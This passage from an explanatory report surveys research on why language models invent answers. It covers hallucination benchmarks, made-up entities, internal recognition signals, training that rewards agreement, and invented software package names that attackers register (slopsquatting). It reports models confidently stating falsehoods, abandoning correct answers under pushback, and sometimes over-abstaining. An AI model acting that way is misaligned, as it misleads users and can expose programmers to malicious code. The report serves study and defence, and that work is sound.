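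The third sense concerns a trade-off between errors and coverage. Kalai and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover all the valid ones. A developer can therefore reduce errors by accepting narrower coverage.

### Errors that are not guesses

Neither account establishes how many false answers come from missing facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one. One prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and gives Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model may choose Einstein despite the word "not" because he is so strongly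 associated with relativity.

Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 of these questions without web search. When the question identified the candidates only by name, the share of wrong choices ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. Many of the errors occurred on questions where the model got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

A second test had 500 everyday choices, each with a tempting wrong option. It builds on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6 percent of cases, GPT in 8.8 percent, Claude in 16.2 percent and DeepSeek in 36.4 percent. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

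Their mathematical explanation is weaker than their experiments. It assumes that the details of the prompt do not change how plausible the two candidates are relative to each other, and it follows almost immediately from this assumption that the more familiar candidate wins. They say the explanation describes certain cases, and that models which have often seen the two cues together may avoid the error.

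The results limit what a scoring rule could achieve. A model that is 90 percent sure of a wrong answer will give it under any threshold below 0.9. The guitarists' problem with Soundslice might have been of this kind. The model may have associated the site with tablature so strongly that this outweighed whatever it had learned about file formats, but nobody has checked. However, the models in these tests had to choose one of two options, so the results don't show whether they would have abstained if they could. They also don't contradict Kalai and colleagues, who count weak models as a separate source of error. Training a model to abstain should mainly prevent errors that come with some sign that the model is unsure.

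### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a type of coal. The models cannot search the web. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

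The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly correctly or declined to answer. A rate of 50 percent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with t = 0.5, except that the instructions don't state the penalty. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent.

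Models have since become far more knowledgeable, and some now guess much less. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to a revised set of questions, version 1.1. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models did slightly worse, with 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

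The model with the best net score often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* currently lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 percent correct and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right, but it still ranks first because that 21 percent is so small.

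That ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The table below shows what four of the models would have scored with a penalty of three or nine points per wrong answer. Some entries are calculated from the published figures, and rounding could change the last column by about ten points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
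|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With a penalty of three, Fable and the two Gemini models score almost the same. With a penalty of nine, Argon leads, and both Claude models would have scored higher by declining every question. This is a little unfair to the Claude models, because they might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned such a heavy penalty. Kalai and colleagues hope that stating the threshold will show whether they would.

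### What the spread says about developers

Leading models range from 4 to 59 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology determines how much they guess. Google's models provide further evidence. In November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro led the original test with a net score of 13 and was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. That works out to about 53 percent correct and 40 percent wrong. Ten months later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the newer model got 50 percent correct on the original version of the test, with a hallucination rate of 15 percent, so about 8 percent of its answers were wrong. Google had cut wrong answers by four-fifths while losing about three points of accuracy. Assuming the newer model is still a transformer, this counts against the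 view that the design compels a model to answer.

The figures don't show how Google did it, or whether its competitors chose their higher rates. A company might accept a high rate because it believes users prefer an attempt to a refusal, or the rate might be a by-product of training for other skills. The rate can also depend on the reasoning effort setting. Carbon's was 11 percent at high effort but only 4 percent at medium.

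Test makers have begun to change the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticized. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was among the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, but Artificial Analysis now also runs its multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that correct answers on AA-Omniscience count for 10 percent of the Intelligence Index, the firm's main ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5 percent.

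Even that smaller weight can make guessing lower a model's score. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers and would guess 30 percent of the rest correctly. If it guesses every time, its accuracy rises to 72 percent, which adds 1.2 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate rises from zero to 100 percent, which lowers the score by five points, assuming that the firm subtracts the rate from 100. The leading models are often only a point or two apart, so a developer has a good reason to prevent such guesses. Three weeks later, OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra with a hallucination rate of 59 percent. It may have been too late to change the model, or the reward for not guessing may still be too small compared with the tests that make up the rest of the index.

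The spread helps a claimant who has to prove fault. Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he could not say what a careful company would have done differently from OpenAI. A claimant today could point to Google's figures and ask why OpenAI had not matched them. The Hangzhou court's standard would help a claimant less, since it required only the measures common in the industry, and many models still guess often.

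OpenAI could point out that GPT-6.2 Astra gets more questions right than any model except Fable, and that the test bars web search, which many assistants use. Kalai and colleagues note, however, that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. The test's questions are also meant for experts, and all of them have true answers. A model that abstains well on them might do poorly on questions about features that don't exist, which have no true answer. The figures therefore show that developers can greatly reduce guessing on one kind of question, but not how many invented refund rules or hot springs that would have prevented.

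### What abstention costs

A model can always avoid guessing by refusing to answer, and a low hallucination rate alone doesn't measure how much help the user loses. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8 percent, but few people would choose it over Fable for advice.

If a model is 60 percent sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is well calibrated, a threshold of t = 0.75 makes it decline them all. This prevents 40 wrong answers but also withholds 60 right ones, which suits people heading into a remote canyon but not the Soundslice guitarists. The strongest argument for letting the user or the deployer set the threshold is that no single value suits both groups. An airline could require near-certainty about refunds but let the same model guess freely when someone wants holiday ideas.

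The best available comparison of leading models suggests a similar trade-off. On the original version of the test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, 13 points more than Gemini 4 Argon. With a hallucination rate of 51 percent, it also gave 11 or 12 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Argon. Their net scores were almost the same, at 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. Someone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one would be better off with Argon.

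But this doesn't measure how many answerable questions Argon refused. It may have declined 13 questions that it could have answered, or it may have known less. To find out which, a tester would have to give the same model the same questions at several confidence thresholds and count how many correct answers are lost as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues suggest an audit of this kind, and say that existing models may or may not pass it. Without such results, neither a developer that defends frequent guessing as necessary for usefulness nor its critics can say how many correct answers a model would lose by guessing less.

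Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, none of which fits neatly into a scoring system of right, wrong or "I don't know". When someone wanted to hear a piece of tablature, a model could have avoided both refusing and inventing a feature by recommending Soundslice for tablature but admitting it was unsure whether Soundslice could read that particular format.

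## Why a question that assumes an option exists draws an invented answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a true answer, but people looking for help often ask questions that have none. Someone who asks "Where is the setting that lets Soundslice read ASCII tablature?" assumes that the setting exists, which linguists call a presupposition. Before Holovaty wrote the importer, the only accurate reply was that there was no such setting. Asking "Is there a setting for that?" does not presuppose that one exists, and the person asking expects either "yes" or "no".

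The wording of a question could matter in court, since the judges in Hamm did not decide whether a company is responsible for false answers to leading questions. A customer who half remembers a feature, or has used it in a rival product, will naturally ask where it is. Companies could reasonably deny responsibility for the answers if only people trying to trick the assistant asked such questions.

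### How to make 62,411 things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured how much the wording matters by asking language models about invented things. They based these on real names from 17 collections covering medicine, science, law, events, places and creative works. For new terms, they joined parts of real words and put the results into real phrases. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For new events and titles, they attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, which produced a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

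This gave them 109,573 candidates. They searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. After thinning out names that repeated the same pattern, they had 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities (named events, places and works).

A name can be missing from Dolma and still be real, especially if someone coined it after 2023, when the collection ends. Jung and Gonen therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up a sample of 2,260 names with Google Search, and it flagged 4.6 percent as real. In a separate check, they found close variants of 6.9 percent in Dolma. Leaving out either group barely changed the results. Two people also compared some of the made-up names with rare real ones and rated the made-up ones less specific, with an average of 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the real ones.

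Jung and Gonen asked the models whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it appeared and where. For some terms, they also asked about the word's origin, its uses and related ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the model had abstained in each answer, by expressing doubt, pointing out a problem with the question, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else. Four people also labelled 120 of the answers, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The hallucination rate in this test is the share of all answers in which the model did not abstain.

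### Whether it exists and what it means

Six small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they made things up in 16.2 percent of answers when asked whether a thing existed and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
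| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

All six models did worse when asked for a meaning, but presupposition can't fully explain this. "When was X first introduced?" assumes that X exists just as much as "What does X mean?" does, yet Llama 3.1 invented dates less often than it confirmed that made-up things existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that the freedom a question leaves also matters. An answer about a date has to give a specific time, while many different explanations could pass as a meaning. Consistent with this, models did worse on questions about a term's origin, uses and related ideas than on questions about dates and places. By that reasoning, "How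 do I do X in this app?" is risky because it assumes the feature exists and leaves room for many plausible answers.

A low rate can also reflect excessive caution. Llama 3.1 and the two Qwen models had the lowest rates overall, but they also tended to abstain more often when asked about well-known things that exist.

### Newer, larger and more specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, most of them on a smaller set of about 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The newest was Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. It confabulated in 6.3 percent of answers when asked whether made-up terms existed, and in 41.6 percent when asked what they meant. For entities, the figures were 9.0 and 30.8 percent. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, confabulated less on the second kind of question, at 37.0 percent for terms and 18.9 percent for entities. Jung and Gonen did not test Gemini 4, whose much lower rate of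 guessing on AA-Omniscience may or may not carry over to things that don't exist.

Larger models were not reliably better. When asked where made-up events and places were, Alibaba's Qwen 3 invented an answer 33 percent of the time with 1.7 billion parameters, 16 percent with 14 billion, and 43 percent with 32 billion. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama explained 51 percent of the made-up terms, about twice as many as the 8-billion version.

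The gap in confabulation rates between the two kinds of question was particularly wide for models that reason in steps before answering. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on its low reasoning setting, confabulated in 4 percent of answers about whether terms existed and 55 percent of answers about what they meant. On the medium setting, the second figure fell to 41 percent, but Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers. The model ran out of space on about a fifth of the questions about meaning at that setting, and it might have done worse on those. The reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning itself contributes.

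Specialist training made one model less likely to invent information and two models more likely to. Google's MedGemma did so in 47 percent of its answers about made-up medical terms, compared with 90 percent for the general model it was based on. But a medical version of Mistral did worse than the original, at 76 percent against 67, and a legal version did much worse, at 90 percent against 64. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a specialist model will recognise that a drug or legal remedy doesn't exist.

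Even an answer that abstains may include invented information. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers, checked the 23 that made specific claims about related things, and found false or invented information in 11. When they asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Mistral replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. A support assistant could similarly be correct that one setting doesn't exist, then recommend another that doesn't exist either. Some models also switched to a similar real term without saying so, which a user could easily miss.

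### Made-up names, real problems and web search

People who write to customer support ask about refunds, menus and walks, and they usually name a real company or place, not something made up like entermolecule chemistry. Jung and Gonen argue that their made-up names can at least stand in for rare real ones. Across different models and questions, abstention on made-up things correlated much more closely with abstention on rare things (0.78) than with abstention on common things (0.31). An obscure software setting is plausibly a rare thing. But an airline still can't use the percentages to work out how often its chatbot will invent a rule, and most of the 23 models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

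The models also had no web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before answering, and that this often helps them abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. They give three reasons why search is not enough. A search for a rare term may return some matches, and the model may still invent an answer because it saw little about the term in training. In languages other than English, a search may find too little even about real things, so the model abstains too often. And some organisations cannot let a model search the web because of privacy, security or cost, including in health care and national security, where mistakes matter most.

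Searching may also fail to expose an invented feature when the product is real. A search for Soundslice and tablature would have found plenty of accurate pages about both. Few companies list what their products can't do, so a model would have had to find no mention of tablature import and infer that it didn't exist.

### How a familiar name can mislead a model

Jung and Gonen found that the same model may deny that something exists when asked directly and then explain what it means. Perhaps the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it to answer. To find out, researchers study the hidden state, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. Some patterns in these numbers, called features or directions, grow stronger when a particular idea is present. Researchers can strengthen or weaken one of these patterns to see how the answer changes.

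In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a base model's activations that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Altering these directions in the chat version changed whether it refused to answer. The researchers concluded that chat training had probably reused a mechanism from pretraining.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. Familiar names activated other features, which suppressed this default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stayed in place and Haiku declined to answer. But after they strengthened the features for a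 known answer, it gave Batkin a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot retrieve the fact. The Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that Karpathy had not written. His name had weakly activated the features for a known answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku declined to answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to be separate from the ones that retrieve facts about it.

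This could explain many invented options, because they usually belong to something real. A model may recognise the name Soundslice but lack information about which file formats it reads. If familiarity makes models less likely to decline, a question about a real product's nonexistent feature may be more likely to draw an invented answer than one about an unknown name, and Jung and Gonen's test would understate the problem. They found that models confabulated somewhat more often about made-up names that closely resembled real ones, although the correlation was only 0.21. Nobody has looked inside the models that invented the options described earlier.

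The Anthropic evidence also has gaps. The researchers had to strengthen or weaken features far beyond their usual levels to get interesting effects, and strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

### Models that notice the problem and answer anyway

Later experiments have confirmed that models can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but not that they decline to answer by default. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A simple measure of the hidden state, taken before the model had written anything, separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet of 2,520 answers about the athletes, two were refusals, one was hedged, and the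 rest stated something as fact, though two-thirds of the athletes were invented or too obscure for the models to have learned about.

Recognising a name also did not guarantee a correct answer. Of the 42 famous athletes, there were none for whom the smallest model was correct all five times, and 19 for whom the largest was. The grading was strict and counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but even under a more lenient standard the smallest model passed on only six.

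*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 factual questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. The date evidently triggered the refusals, since the model never refused questions about obscure earlier facts, even though it got two-thirds of them wrong or nearly wrong. Kazei could push the model's hidden state in a direction that made most false answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became real refusals. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how an answer begins rather than what the model knows.

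Haiku declines by default unless the subject is familiar, while the Polish models and Qwen attempt an answer almost regardless of familiarity. Training probably explains much of the difference. When the Anthropic researchers dropped the usual chat format and had Haiku complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "pickleball". Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. That fits Llama's low rate in the table and Gemma's high one, but it is weak evidence because Qwen did nearly as well as Llama.

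A model can also detect that a question is impossible and still answer it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, mathematical and programming questions that had no valid answer. One question asked for the result of applying a text command to a number, which only produces an error in Python. The models often gave a result anyway. Yet a single direction in the hidden state distinguished possible from impossible questions before the answer began. Given a random question of each kind, it correctly identified the impossible one about 94 percent of the time.

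This direction had almost nothing in common with the one behind refusals of harmful requests, so training a model to refuse dangerous instructions would not necessarily teach it to reject impossible ones. In the models where the effect was clearest, strengthening or weakening the signal changed the behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random change did. The models therefore had usable information but made too little use of it in their ordinary answers. Du and Hu limit this conclusion to mathematics and code, where formal rules determine what is impossible. Whether an app has a certain menu is a matter of fact, and a model that has never seen the menu described may have no such signal to use.

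*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) examines an alternative to refusing, which is to give a less specific answer that is still true. The model in that study also had a signal for unfamiliar names, but it favored specific answers even for those. When asked how to import a file into an unfamiliar app, a person might say that import options are usually in the file menu, while a model with this tendency is more likely to name an exact menu path.

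### Training a model to agree

Assistants may also accept a false premise because their training rewards agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to write answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that go along with their assumptions, the scoring model can learn to give those answers higher scores.

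*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth, when sycophantic answers are more common among high-scoring answers than among all the model's answers. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 possible answers accept a false premise, but six of the ten highest-scoring ones do. Training that favours high scores will raise that share towards 60 percent. If only two of the top ten accept the premise, the same training will reduce the share.

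*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on people's preferences makes models sycophantic. The study used three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. It measured whether the models abandoned correct answers, echoed users' opinions, and flattered users or accepted their framing of a problem. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, when the models had only been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

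Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' preference for answers that agree with them. That weakens developers' possible defence that their models merely give people what they want. The finding matters less to a claimant, because the developer runs every stage of training.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly link models' tendency to agree with their tendency to invent answers. They found small groups of neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, whose activity predicted whether an answer would be false. When they amplified these neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and to abandon correct answers when challenged. They call the common factor "over-compliance" and trace it to pretraining.

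Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work on two small models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They confirmed that such neurons help predict false answers, but switching them off changed accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other. Most of the neurons also had close substitutes elsewhere in the network, so confabulation does not start in these neurons alone. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so the effect on questions with false premises remains unconfirmed.

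### When the user objects

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated a model's openness to suggestion from its confidence in its own answer. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". Before the suggestion, the model's lead for its own answer is

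gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The gap between a model's own answer and a suggested one is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The suggestion reduces this gap by an amount called the push, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the suggested one 20 percent, the gap is about 1.1. If the probabilities are 90 and 3 percent, the gap is about 3.4. The same push of 2 changes the answer in the first case but not in the second.

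Every base model Yao and colleagues tested deferred to claims in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The deference was there before later training, which made the models firmer. A question that assumes a setting exists also contains a claim, so models may defer to it too, though the study did not test presuppositions. Deferring is usually sensible, because most people who ask where something is are right that it exists.

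Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When Yao and colleagues replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept it. The versions with further training dropped correct answers more often, even among answers held equally firmly. If the objection named another option, most of these models gave up firm answers almost as readily as weak ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, however, the base models gave in more often than the finished ones. That test used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, including ones with reasons and citations, so the two results may not conflict.

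Neither experiment measured how often a model defends something it has invented, as the app in Hangzhou defended its campus before giving in. An assistant might repeat an invention because training made it firmer, and later give in because it defers to the user. But the same training also makes models abandon correct answers, so a user who asks "Are you sure?" learns little about whether the option exists, whether the assistant repeats its answer or gives in.

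## Whether an automatic check can catch invented options: the evidence from software packages

Before the answer reaches the user, a program can run an existence check, which looks up the option in a source that the model cannot influence, rather than asking the assistant again.

Software packages are the best-measured case. A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own, and coding assistants often recommend packages. Public registries, such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript, list the packages that exist. A program can therefore check hundreds of thousands of answers by looking up each package name in the registry, whereas checking a refund rule or a walking route takes some knowledge of the airline or the mountain.

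### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The tasks came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and from descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7 percent of these did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2 percent for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

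Many of the invented package names recurred. When Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times, 43 percent of the names came back every time and 39 percent never did. Only 13 percent of the invented names were within two characters of a real one.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. None of the five is among the strongest models available now.

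| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 32% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1 percent of its answers with usable code contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the models compared.

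DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. But the best of the five models only matches GPT-4 Turbo, which is two years older, even though the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. This comparison is rough because the two studies extracted package names from the answers differently.

The rates also depend heavily on the task. In Churilov's test, prompts based on package descriptions produced invented names about twice as often as real Stack Overflow questions did. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found that modern coding models invented almost no packages on ordinary programming tasks. Programmers will therefore seldom meet an invented package in routine work, but may meet several when looking for something obscure.

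### How a check can be wrong

The first three versions of Churilov's paper overstated how often models invent packages. They compared the models' suggestions with package lists from 2025, so any package published after the list but before the model's answer counted as invented.

They also confused the name a Python program uses to import a package with the package's name in the registry. The two can differ, as with the image library that PyPI lists as Pillow but programs import as PIL. If a model writes "import PIL", the code is correct, but a checker that expects the names to match will look for the wrong package.

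For the fourth version, in November 2026, Churilov first removed import names that a public table links to a real package. Churilov kept a name if a model had also used it in an install command, because that command fetches whatever is registered under that exact name. The next step was to look up the remaining names in the live registries, using two independent methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if neither method found it in either of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed or a server returned an error, the name counted as unknown.

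For every package that did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. This separated packages that already existed when the model answered from names that the model had invented and someone registered afterwards.

These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Haiku's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages and 51 were names of packages that already existed. If an assistant had relied on the earlier check, about one in six of its rejections would therefore have been of a correct name.

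*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. Modules such as "math" come with Python and don't need to be downloaded, so they aren't in the registry. Counting them as invented raised the measured rate of invented packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. If checks can be this inaccurate even with an official list of names, a company should test its own check on correct answers as well as false ones.

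### Names that attackers can register

An invented package can become real because anyone can publish under an unused name, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews new packages before publication. Slopsquatting means registering a name that models tend to invent, so that people who follow the models' advice install the attacker's code. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that the word came out of a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so the code may do damage before the programmer reads any of it.

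The attack depends on a model inventing the same name repeatedly, and different models often invent the same names too. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 different names invented but 42 percent of all invented mentions. This concentration also helps defenders, because a registry can block a short list of names. PyPI's rules already prevented outsiders from registering more than half of the PyPI names on an earlier version of Churilov's list.

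Within roughly six months, 25 of the invented names, about 1 percent, were registered. At least one of these packages carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders also register names, so the number of attacks is unknown. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time, yet only one of them was registered. The study was too small to rule out that publishing the names had a moderate effect on registrations.

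At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. On npm, 13 of them are now harmless placeholders, which would pass a simple check that the package exists.

Spracklen and colleagues consider a plain lookup ineffective because an attacker can register the name first. By Churilov's count, a lookup in November would still have caught 2,257 of the 2,282 names, but those were harmless because no package was registered under them. The install command already checks whether a package exists, so if it doesn't, the command fails with an error and the programmer loses a minute. Only a registered package can carry malware, and a lookup wouldn't flag it.

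Places differ from packages because nobody can register an invented hot spring in Weldborough. Visitors discover that it doesn't exist only after a long drive, so looking it up beforehand would save them much more trouble than it saves a programmer. An invented festival is more like a package, because a scammer could set up a booking page for it.

A package that exists can still be a bad recommendation. *YUL* (2026) reports that coding agents chose an outdated version of a package in 29 percent of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39 percent with DeepSeek.

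### Who is responsible when an attacker steps in

Suppose an assistant recommends a package it has invented, an attacker has registered a package under that name, and the attacker's package steals the passwords on a programmer's computer. The attacker is liable, but the programmer will probably never find out who it was. Whether the assistant's developer is also liable depends partly on how the law treats a crime that someone else's carelessness made possible.

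In common-law countries, a careless person can often escape liability when someone else's deliberate crime directly caused the harm. The defence is much weaker if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In a 1948 English case, a decorator who left a client's house unlocked had to pay for what a thief took. A developer would struggle to argue that slopsquatting was unforeseeable, because the security researcher Bar Lanyado described such attacks in 2023, and Spracklen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, all of which replied. The programmer would still have to show which reasonable precaution the developer failed to take.

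The EU's Product Liability Directive is stricter on this point, since a manufacturer owes the injured person the same amount even if a third party helped cause the damage. But it would help few victims of slopsquatting, because companies cannot claim under it and it does not cover work data.

The programmer's own carelessness also matters. Before running an install command copied from a chat, a programmer can open the package's page to see how old the package is and who maintains it. A court could reasonably expect that of a professional, much as judges expect lawyers to look up the cases they cite.

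That argument fails when an agent picks, installs and runs a package without asking, because the user may never see the package's name. Microsoft's terms would still make the user responsible if Copilot did this, but the company that built the agent decided whether it could install software without approval. That company could make the agent stop whenever a package is only days old or has almost no users. If the user has turned off that safeguard, or told the agent to install any package it selects, the user bears more of the responsibility.

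According to *YUL*, other existing safeguards limit the damage by restricting which commands an agent may run and what those commands can reach, but they do not check which package it chooses. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that agents are far better at noticing a bad name than a bad source.

### Comparing the remedies

Spracklen and colleagues tried several remedies on two small open models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested another in *PackMonitor*, using the same models and tasks. The table shows the share of recommended packages that were invented.

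| Remedy | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% | |
| Asking the model to check its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% | Extra rounds of generation |
| Adding real package names to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% | A search before each answer |
| Retraining on answers without invented names | 2.7% | 10.3% | Coding scores fell from 51% to 25% and from 20% to 16% |
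| Restricting names during generation | 0% | 0% | Answers took 13% and 24% longer |

Self-checking helped CodeLlama least because that model called almost any name valid.

#### Restricting what the model can write

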